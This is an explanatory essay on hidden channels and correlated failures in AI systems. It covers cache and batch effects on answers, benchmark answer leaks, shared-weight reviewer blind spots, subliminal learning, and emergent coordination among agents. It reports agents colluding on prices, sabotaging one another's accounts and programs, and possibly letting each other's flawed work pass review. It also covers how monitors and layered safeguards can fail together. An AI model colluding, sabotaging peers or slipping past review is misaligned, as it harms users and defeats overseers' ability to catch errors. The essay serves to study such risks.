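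A negative timing test doesn't prove that a service has no cache. Replies from DeepSeek's service indicated that it was using one, but the researchers couldn't detect it from response times. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, so the cache didn't leak information between customers.

### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Other customers' requests can also affect a model's answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model server may add numbers in a different order when it has more requests in a batch. The differences are normally tiny, but one can change which word the model ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

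Developers had long noticed that a model could answer the same prompt differently even when set to choose its top-ranked word every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argued that the main cause was the changing load on the server, which changes the size of the batches, and not parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, as many had believed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server can give repeatable results for a particular batch, but a customer can't predict which batch a request will join.

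A forum summary of the company's post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. Chugh adds in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) were the same in every answer, after which 992 continued one way and eight another. The company then replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In one speed test, the new version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the old one.

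A diagram of the service would have no arrow from one customer's request to another customer's answer. These experiments show that the request can influence the answer, but not that a customer can read anyone else's text or steer an answer in a chosen direction. Ordinary users may never care about this influence, but it matters more in safety testing, because whether a model misbehaves in a particular run could depend on what else the server was doing.

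Caches can change answers too. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran an agent on 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use, with the prompt cache on and off. The server handled one request at a time, so batching played no part. Turning the cache on changed the agent's actions in 36.2% of the tasks, or 75.0% when the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits instead of 16. With the cache off, repeated runs were always identical. The changes affected the results of individual tasks but not overall accuracy, so a developer watching only the average score wouldn't notice them. A tester who had saved the prompt, the model version and all the settings might still be unable to reproduce a run without knowing what the cache contained.

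In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal requirement for this problem that closely resembles noninterference. Two requests with the same prompt and random seed must produce exactly the same numbers, whatever other requests the server handles and whatever is in its cache. They tested vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, in modes meant to prevent such variation. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups matched in every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests of every kind. One vLLM setup matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between a prompt processed alone and the same prompt processed in a batch. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug, but a developer who turns on a "batch-invariant" mode can't assume that it works for every model.

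Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, and used a computer to check a proof that it meets their requirement. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons. But the requirement covers only what each answer contains. The researchers deliberately left out when it arrives, and Vosti still reuses work from earlier prompts. If unrelated customers shared such a server, one might still learn about another's prompts from the response times, even though the proof rules out leaks through the content of the answers.

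### Answers on the open web

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. A diagram of the test would show searches going from the agent to the web and pages coming back, with no arrow from the test's answers to the agent. But if somebody has published the answers online, the agent can still receive them in the pages it reads.

Anthropic had checked Claude Opus 4.6's results for "unintended solutions" of this sort, and corrected the model's system card when an improved check found more. The new check flagged three in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The check also flagged 11 in a multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems. The agents still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

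Rerunning the problems with the leaks removed is a small version of Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test. The results suggest that the agents didn't need the leaked information for most of these problems. The corrections were small, although they cover only the leaks the improved check could detect.

An agent could cause such a leak by posting a comment, or by running a search that leads a website to create a public page. An agent in a later test could then find the comment or page. Most diagrams would show two test runs a month apart as unconnected boxes, yet there would be no obvious limit on how much could pass between them, since a single page can hold a complete solution. Astra's interactions with OpenAI's simulated message board suggest that a model will sometimes respond to what other agents seem to have left behind. Wiping the sandbox between runs doesn't remove what is already on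 the web, and a blocklist helps only with pages that someone has already found.

### Reasoning that reached the scoring code

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, scoring code rates the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety teams look for warning signs in this text, so they don't want training to teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it still did not train on the model's reasoning. A diagram of this design would have an arrow from the answer to the scoring code, but none from the reasoning.

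In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the scoring code had been able to see the model's reasoning in some training episodes. This created a path from the reasoning to the score that the intended design ruled out. Outsiders couldn't have discovered it by using the finished model, which looks the same to a customer whether or not its training scores depended on its reasoning.

A program that receives the full record of an attempt, including the reasoning, may use only the final answer. A developer could apply the deletion test here too, by removing the reasoning from saved attempts, scoring them again and counting how many scores change. If none do, exposing the reasoning probably had little effect. If many do, training may have rewarded the model for reasoning in a particular way, and the effects would be in weights that every instance shares.

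The proportion of episodes affected limits how many scores could have changed this way, but not how much the model's behaviour changed, because a few consistent rewards might reinforce a habit that a larger number of random ones would not.

### No useful system passes completely

If every noticeable difference counts as interference, almost every useful system allows some. *Noninterference and nondeducability*, a set of Purdue University course slides, points out that even a password check has to reveal something about the password. A person whose guess is rejected learns that the password is something else. Lampson considered a rule of total isolation, under which a confined program could not call any other program, and dismissed it as "quite impractical".

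Closing every channel can also reduce performance. Other slides from Purdue University summarize a reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner, who concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to slow systems unreasonably. Some of today's remedies involve the same trade-off. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that pads its batches to a fixed size while generating text, so that the number of real requests no longer affects the answers. This is another form of masking, and the server has to process the padding, although *CoRun* argues that this adds less overhead than making every calculation independent of batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the overhead of producing repeatable answers may be why developers have largely confined them to debugging and verification.

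In practice, analysts can measure each channel and decide whether it matters. Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as an easier alternative to closing it. The analysts Kemmerer describes estimate how many bits per second a channel can carry, then block it, add noise or leave it alone.

Limiting a channel's capacity works well for protecting large secrets. Copying two terabytes of model weights through Kemmerer's fastest channel would take about 100 years. But his typical channel, at 20 bits per second, could carry a 128-bit encryption key in less than seven seconds, and a single bit may be enough to tell an agent that it is in a test. Analysts therefore also have to consider what information could pass, who would receive it and how they could use it. A leak of the prompts themselves, such as the one Together AI's *Security event* (2026) reported to customers, is generally more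 serious than a cache leak that lets an attacker confirm a guess.

Bits per second are also a poor measure when the concern is influence rather than secrecy, because a busy server can change an agent's answer without anyone sending a message. It is more useful to measure how often the other party's activity changes the result, as Patodiya's 36.2% does, and how serious the changes are. By that standard, a path into a model's training can deserve more attention than a much faster path between two customers, because training can affect every later copy of the model.

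None of this helps with channels that nobody has found, because an analyst can't estimate their capacity or consequences. The most dependable protection against them is to share less. Running the reviewer on different machines from the agents it reviews would cost more, but it would remove every channel that depends on sharing those machines, including any the analyst failed to list.

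## Shared weights and the assumption of independent parts

Running the reviewer on its own machines doesn't prevent mistakes that come from its weights. If agents A and B have the same weights, all three can make the same mistake without exchanging messages.

### Multiplying two boxes

Suppose one model writes code and another reviews it. The writer makes a serious security mistake in one change out of ten, and the reviewer misses one mistake out of ten. A reader who sees a diagram with each model in its own box may multiply the two rates (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) and expect about 10 flawed changes in every 1,000 to get through. This is correct only if the reviewer is as good at spotting the writer's mistakes as anyone else's. If both models treat an unsafe function as safe, the writer will use it and the reviewer will approve it.

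Engineers call the failure of several parts for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1974 and began in the nuclear industry, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*. For two similar parts, it gives:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

- Q is the probability that each part fails.
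- β (beta) is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause, which makes both parts fail.

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers the two parts failing separately by coincidence. With Q = 0.1, the results are:

| β | Shared cause | Coincidence | Both fail | Flawed changes approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0181 | 18 |
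| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 |

At β = 0.5, the reviewer misses 52.5% of the writer's mistakes, although it misses only 10% of mistakes in general. A company that tested its reviewer on mistakes planted by human programmers could measure the 10% and never discover the higher rate.

Assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as the parts become more reliable. If each of two parts fails once in 1,000 times and β is only 0.1, assuming independence gives one joint failure in a million, but the formula gives about one in 10,000, nearly all from the shared cause.

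An analyst can include this in a fault tree by drawing the shared cause as its own branch, beside the branch in which both parts fail separately. Choosing β is harder. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the model, which estimate β from records of past failures, from experts' scores for a system's defences, or from both. AI companies don't have decades of failure records for their reviewer models. The scoring methods at least give a reason to choose a higher β, because several of them take into account how similar the parts are, and two instances with the same weights are about as similar as parts can be.

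### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure with N-version programming. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, the finished programs run together, and a vote decides the output. If the teams make different mistakes, the majority will nearly always be right. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs in the system that controls its slats and flaps.

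John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

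Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two tests. Chance can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference over so many tests.

One shared mistake was about geometry. The programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. If those failures had been independent, both programs would have failed together about once in 117 million tests. The students hadn't copied from each other. Knight and Leveson suggest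 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input. These counts can differ, since some of the faults that made Knight and Leveson's programs fail together looked unrelated.

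The reply gives one side of the dispute, but it includes a result that is hard to blame on poor method. A NASA study of 20 programs also rejected independence. Those programs were developed in much the same way as the UCLA ones, and one of the critics worked on the study.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one small problem, and they didn't claim that N-version programming was useless. A vote among three of their programs failed in 0.004% of tests on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. That is a large improvement, though the figure would have been about 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

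Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. Knight and Leveson's versions were at least written by different students, whereas a single model can write all the versions of a program.

### When language models are wrong together

Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistake, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

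| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The last row is more useful to someone choosing a reviewer. Being from the same company raised two models' already high agreement rate by only a few points. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and similar factors.

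Company names can also be misleading. One model from Google and one from a firm called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so an analyst would naturally have drawn them as separate boxes.

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency is the agreement above that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

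k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. They then asked nine models to judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers.

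AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

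These models were from 2024 or earlier, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That gap could partly reflect weak models outvoting a strong one. Still, for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but voting often failed to select it.

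Mistakes in the answer keys could inflate all of these figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 gave the same answer. They may have shared a misconception, but the official answer may also have been wrong. Faulty questions would matter most for the best models because they would make up a larger share of those models' few apparent mistakes. This might partly explain the finding that capable models make similar mistakes.

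The figures also don't give a value for β. The leaderboard percentages measure how similar two models' wrong answers are when both fail, whereas β depends on how often both fail. Reviewing code is also a different task from answering multiple-choice questions. The studies do show that a second model's approval is weaker evidence than a diagram with two boxes suggests, even when different companies made the models.

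### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Related models can also pick up each other's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, as *Subliminal Steering* (2026) recounts. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
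2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and the marks between them.
3. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one version, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student did so in up to 50.4% after training on the numbers.

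The filter had worked as intended, since no list contained any words. But the teacher's preference had slightly changed which numbers it chose, and each list looked ordinary when checked on its own. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal came from the numbers' frequencies alone. They replaced every number in a set of lists with a random one, keeping each number about as common as it had been in the teacher's output. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40–92% of the preference in a family of small models called Pythia, and 5–36% in another called OLMo. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models probably depended more on context or order.

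Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting weights. In a given model, the weight change that creates a preference for wolves also happens to alter which numbers the model chooses. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to produce those numbers tends to undergo the same change, so it acquires the preference too. In an unrelated model, the numbers and the preference needn't be linked. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the internal changes behind a preference are partly specific to one model, which supports this account.

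Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by training Pythia students on numbers from teachers that were related to them to different degrees. A run counted as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student, whose numbers had come from a teacher with no added preference:

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in the preference in those runs |
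|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The median rise for unrelated models was tiny, but the largest was 61.1 points. A shared starting model therefore makes a great difference but is not strictly necessary, though Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested it might be.

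Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues got a transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so training all the weights doesn't always remove the effect. Most of their experiments used Pythia models with only 160 million weights, and results could differ in the far larger models that companies sell.

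Subliminal learning requires training, so agents A and B can't affect each other this way while their weights stay fixed. It matters when a company uses one model's output to train another, or has one model score another's attempts during training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden trait could reach a student through the judge's scores alone, and that the effect was stronger when judge and student were the same model. *Subliminal Steering* reports that other researchers have transferred misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

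On a data flow diagram, this path would be an arrow from the teacher through a filter to the student, with a label such as "number lists". An analyst who inspected the data would find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to ask whether the teacher and student started from the same weights, which the diagram normally doesn't show.

### Safety techniques that could fail together

AI developers often describe their safeguards as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, each of which might stop a failure that the others miss. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and having ten safeguards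 gives no more protection than having one.

Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems (making them behave as people intend) against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers; in the second, another AI rates them; in the third, a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that five conditions could defeat all three:

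- AI capabilities become very great or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in its training to pretend to be aligned.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking an answer turns out to be not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations.

The two techniques that rely on AI supervision have a further weakness, because the supervising model might collude with the model in training. The remaining condition, that developers won't accept a technique's cost, threatens two of the more unusual proposals but not these three, which are cheap.

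Dung and Mai found it more promising to combine techniques with different weaknesses, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each technique compensates for most of the other's weaknesses, but dangerous generalization could make both fail.

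Dung and Mai argue from how the techniques work, without measuring any failures, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. A different list of conditions would give a different amount of overlap. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing at the same time. For example, human raters might lose track of a model's work long before an AI rater did. The analysis is better read as a list of possible common causes to investigate than as an estimate of β. It does show that techniques can have a common cause of failure without sharing a part, since human raters and AI raters could both fail because the model under training was pretending.

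### What different prompts, tools and vendors change

Two instances with the same weights still don't have to fail together. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed how much a model's behaviour can depend on the harness around it, and even the effects of subliminal learning depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues' student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the standard prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% when they left that prompt out. A reviewer has a different prompt and task from the writer, so a model that makes a mistake while writing a long program may recognize it when asked to look for flaws.

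Even programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same tests. Four of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment compared the cosines of two angles as if that were equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. The mistake made each of the four fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

Changing a reviewer's tools and information probably helps more than changing its prompt. A reviewer that runs the code can discover that it crashes, even if the model would have missed this by reading it. A reviewer that doesn't see the writer's explanation has to form its own view of the code. Some checks need no model, such as a rule that stops any program from opening an outside connection. A false belief in the weights can't weaken that rule unless the same model wrote it.

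OpenAI called for independent controls after the Hugging Face incident, and a reviewer model from another company might provide one. The evidence suggests that this would greatly reduce subliminal transfer but do less about ordinary mistakes, because models from different companies already share many of them. Using such a reviewer may still be worthwhile, but a company that does so can't multiply the two models' failure rates as if β were zero.

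A better approach is for a company to collect the writer's real mistakes, found later by people or through failures in use, and measure how many the reviewer misses. Suppose both failure rates are 10%, as in the earlier example, but the reviewer misses 30% of the writer's mistakes. Both then fail on 3% of changes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.24. Repeating the test with other reviewers would show whether a different vendor, prompt or set of tools lowers β.

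A test like this covers ordinary mistakes. It doesn't show whether instances of one model would deliberately let each other's work through, which they might do without exchanging messages. It also can't support claims about very rare failures. A few hundred examples can show that a reviewer misses 30% of a writer's mistakes, but not that the pair will fail together only once in a million changes. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software needs.

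## Coordination that pairwise arrows cannot show

Measuring how often a reviewer misses a writer's mistakes covers two boxes in the diagram together. Larger groups can behave in ways that an analyst would not expect from studying any two of their members, so the analyst could check the arrows between every pair of agents and still misjudge the group.

### Three coins

Toss two fair coins, A and B, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Four outcomes are equally likely:

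| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The information that X gives about Y is I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once you know X. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty. If you learn that A is 0, C could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so you have learned nothing about C. The same goes for every other pair:

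- I(A; B) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(A; C) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(B; C) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits
- I(A and B together; C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

An analyst who observed the coins two at a time, and drew an arrow wherever one gave information about another, would draw no arrows. An engineer who knew how C was made would correctly draw arrows from A and B to C, but studying what passes along just one of those arrows would not help predict C, because the rule that determines C needs both inputs.

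Synergy is information that several parts provide only in combination. A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss it. Suppose agent A uploads a random string of bits, and agent B uploads a secret key combined with that string by exclusive-or. Each upload alone looks like noise, but anyone who has both can recover the key.

### Joint information in groups of models

Emergent coordination is joint behaviour of several agents that nobody designed and that no agent shows when studied alone. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for it with a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. If all ten react the same way, the total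 swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by reacting differently from one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with each of three prompts: a plain prompt, one that gave every agent its own persona, and one that also told agents to think about what the others might do. One test measured how well two agents' current guesses together predicted their next guesses, beyond what either agent's guess predicted alone. For all three prompts, this synergy was higher than in shuffled versions of the data.

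The evidence is weaker than that suggests. In a second test, about 3.5% of the groups had results significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The result became highly significant only when Riedl pooled the groups, so it seems to reflect a slight tendency across many of them. The three prompts also led to similar success rates.

Riedl then checked whether three agents predicted the group's error better than the best two of them did. In the groups told to think about others, which were the ones that settled into stable coordination, the third agent added almost nothing to the prediction. Riedl attributes this to every agent adjusting to the same total. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* argues for tests of this kind in general. Here the test was useful partly because it showed that the stable groups didn't depend on three-way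 synergy.

Coordination can be missing from a diagram for more ordinary reasons. Agents can exchange messages, respond to traces that others leave in a shared environment, or make the same choice without contact because they reason alike.

### Messages

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied agents that exchanged nearly the simplest messages possible. In groups of 24 agents, the software repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, including its partners' choices, but its prompt didn't mention a wider group.

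With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. A diagram could correctly show each exchange as an arrow between two agents and still give a reader no reason to expect a convention across the group.

The groups also favoured certain letters, even with two models whose individual agents showed no significant preference in their first choice. The preference appeared once agents had a history. In a version with only the letters M and Q, agents with a particular history of two failed rounds chose M 84.8% of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that history, agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

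That makes the bias less mysterious, because a tester could find it in a single agent by giving that agent the right history. Whether behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone has studied each agent on its own.

Newer models can do much more with messages. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to work on. Each copy could test only eight inputs per function and was scored on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board but included no instruction to use it and no description of other agents.

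Of the 13 models, GPT-6 Astra posted the most on the message board, at about 35 messages per run, while four models posted none. Google's Argon 4 posted about 29, and its average score rose the most, from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, out of 1. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their remaining tests until it had shared its first results, and they then divided the work. A diagram would show five agents connected to a board, but not this division of labour, which they worked out during the run.

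### Traces in a shared environment

Agents can coordinate without knowing that other agents are there. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. No prompt mentioned other agents or revealed that all four used the same store. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which total 34, and multiply the result by a number it didn't have. Another agent could work out that number, 39, from the digits of 659838. Each saved its own half, checked the store again, found the other half and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

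With Astra, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and left everything else the same, the agents succeeded in none. A second researcher built a separate version of the experiment from a written description and got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private stores. This deletion test for noninterference shows that the shared store carried the missing numbers. It doesn't show that either agent meant to help the other, since saving an intermediate result is ordinary.

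One sentence in the prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, the number of runs in which any Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. An analyst reviewing the prompt would probably have considered the instruction harmless.

Prices are another kind of trace. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other contact. Both prompts asked for long-run profit, and neither suggested cooperating. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, and the one that emphasized profit more brought the firms' combined profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers replaced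 an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. This suggests that the agents kept prices up partly because they expected a price cut to provoke retaliation.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) followed up this work with a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, so competition should push prices down to cost. Agents that set a price every round from a full history, including the rival's prices, still kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. The harness therefore affected prices, as well as the model and prompt. A standard learning algorithm with no language model also kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself, so high prices alone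 don't prove that agents have understood each other.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes larger markets of three to eight agents. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one matched prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also match if they competed down to cost. Knowing how far above cost the prices stayed would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

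### The same choice without contact

Copies of a model can coordinate even when nothing passes between them. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as to name any city in the world. Some were free to give any valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some earned a reward for differing. The percentages show how often two partners gave the same answer:

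| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Most of the agreement between copies existed before they had any reason to agree. The reward for matching added 14 points, and telling a model that its partner was an identical copy added fewer than two more points. Copies were much worse than people at avoiding each other, which is a problem wherever safety or efficiency depends on agents doing different things.

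Anthropic saw the same tendency in agents at work. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. As with the mistakes shared by models from the same family, the agents may have no connection for an analyst to find.

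Coordination is harder when agents must take complementary actions rather than give the same answer. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) that leading models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that newer coding agents can coordinate with such partners, including those from other model families. An assessment that relies on agents failing to coordinate could be out of date as soon as the next model is released.

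### Which risks a diagram of single agents reveals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The experiments above include examples of miscoordination and collusion. In an example of conflict, Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different language, without mentioning the other agents. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's programs. Newer models usually reached a truce eventually, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98% of runs.

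Suppose an analyst has a diagram that gives each agent's task and connections, and examines one agent at a time:

| Failure | Meaning | What the diagram could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible goals get in one another's way. | All the agents use one job queue. | They will all flood it at once. |
| Conflict | Agents pursue goals that can't all be met. | Three agents have incompatible instructions for one program. | They will sabotage one another. |
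| Collusion | Agents cooperate at someone else's expense. | Sellers can see one another's prices. | They will keep those prices high. |

Conflict is the easiest to anticipate if somebody compares the agents' tasks. STPA's extension for coordination would prompt that comparison, but only among agents the analyst already considers connected.

The same report lists seven factors that make such failures more likely. A diagram shows one of them, information asymmetries, well because it can show which agent receives what information. It can also show the routes involved in network effects and multi-agent security, but not how far a false belief or an attack would spread. The other factors are selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, and emergent agency, in which a group pursues something that none of its members pursues alone. These develop through repeated interaction,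 and a drawing of separate agents cannot represent them.

### What survives the controls

Similar prompts and training could produce agreement that looks like coordination. The shared-store result is least vulnerable to this objection, because the private-store runs used the same model and prompt. How often agents coordinate this way is much less certain. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and instructions, Astra agents still read one another's entries in 41 of 50 runs, but both submitted the right answer in only 13. Several other models stopped using one another's entries altogether.

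High prices also persisted when Fish and colleagues paired different kinds of pricing agents. Eichhorn and colleagues tested only groups of identical copies, so their results don't show whether a model that posts freely among its own copies would also do so among different models.

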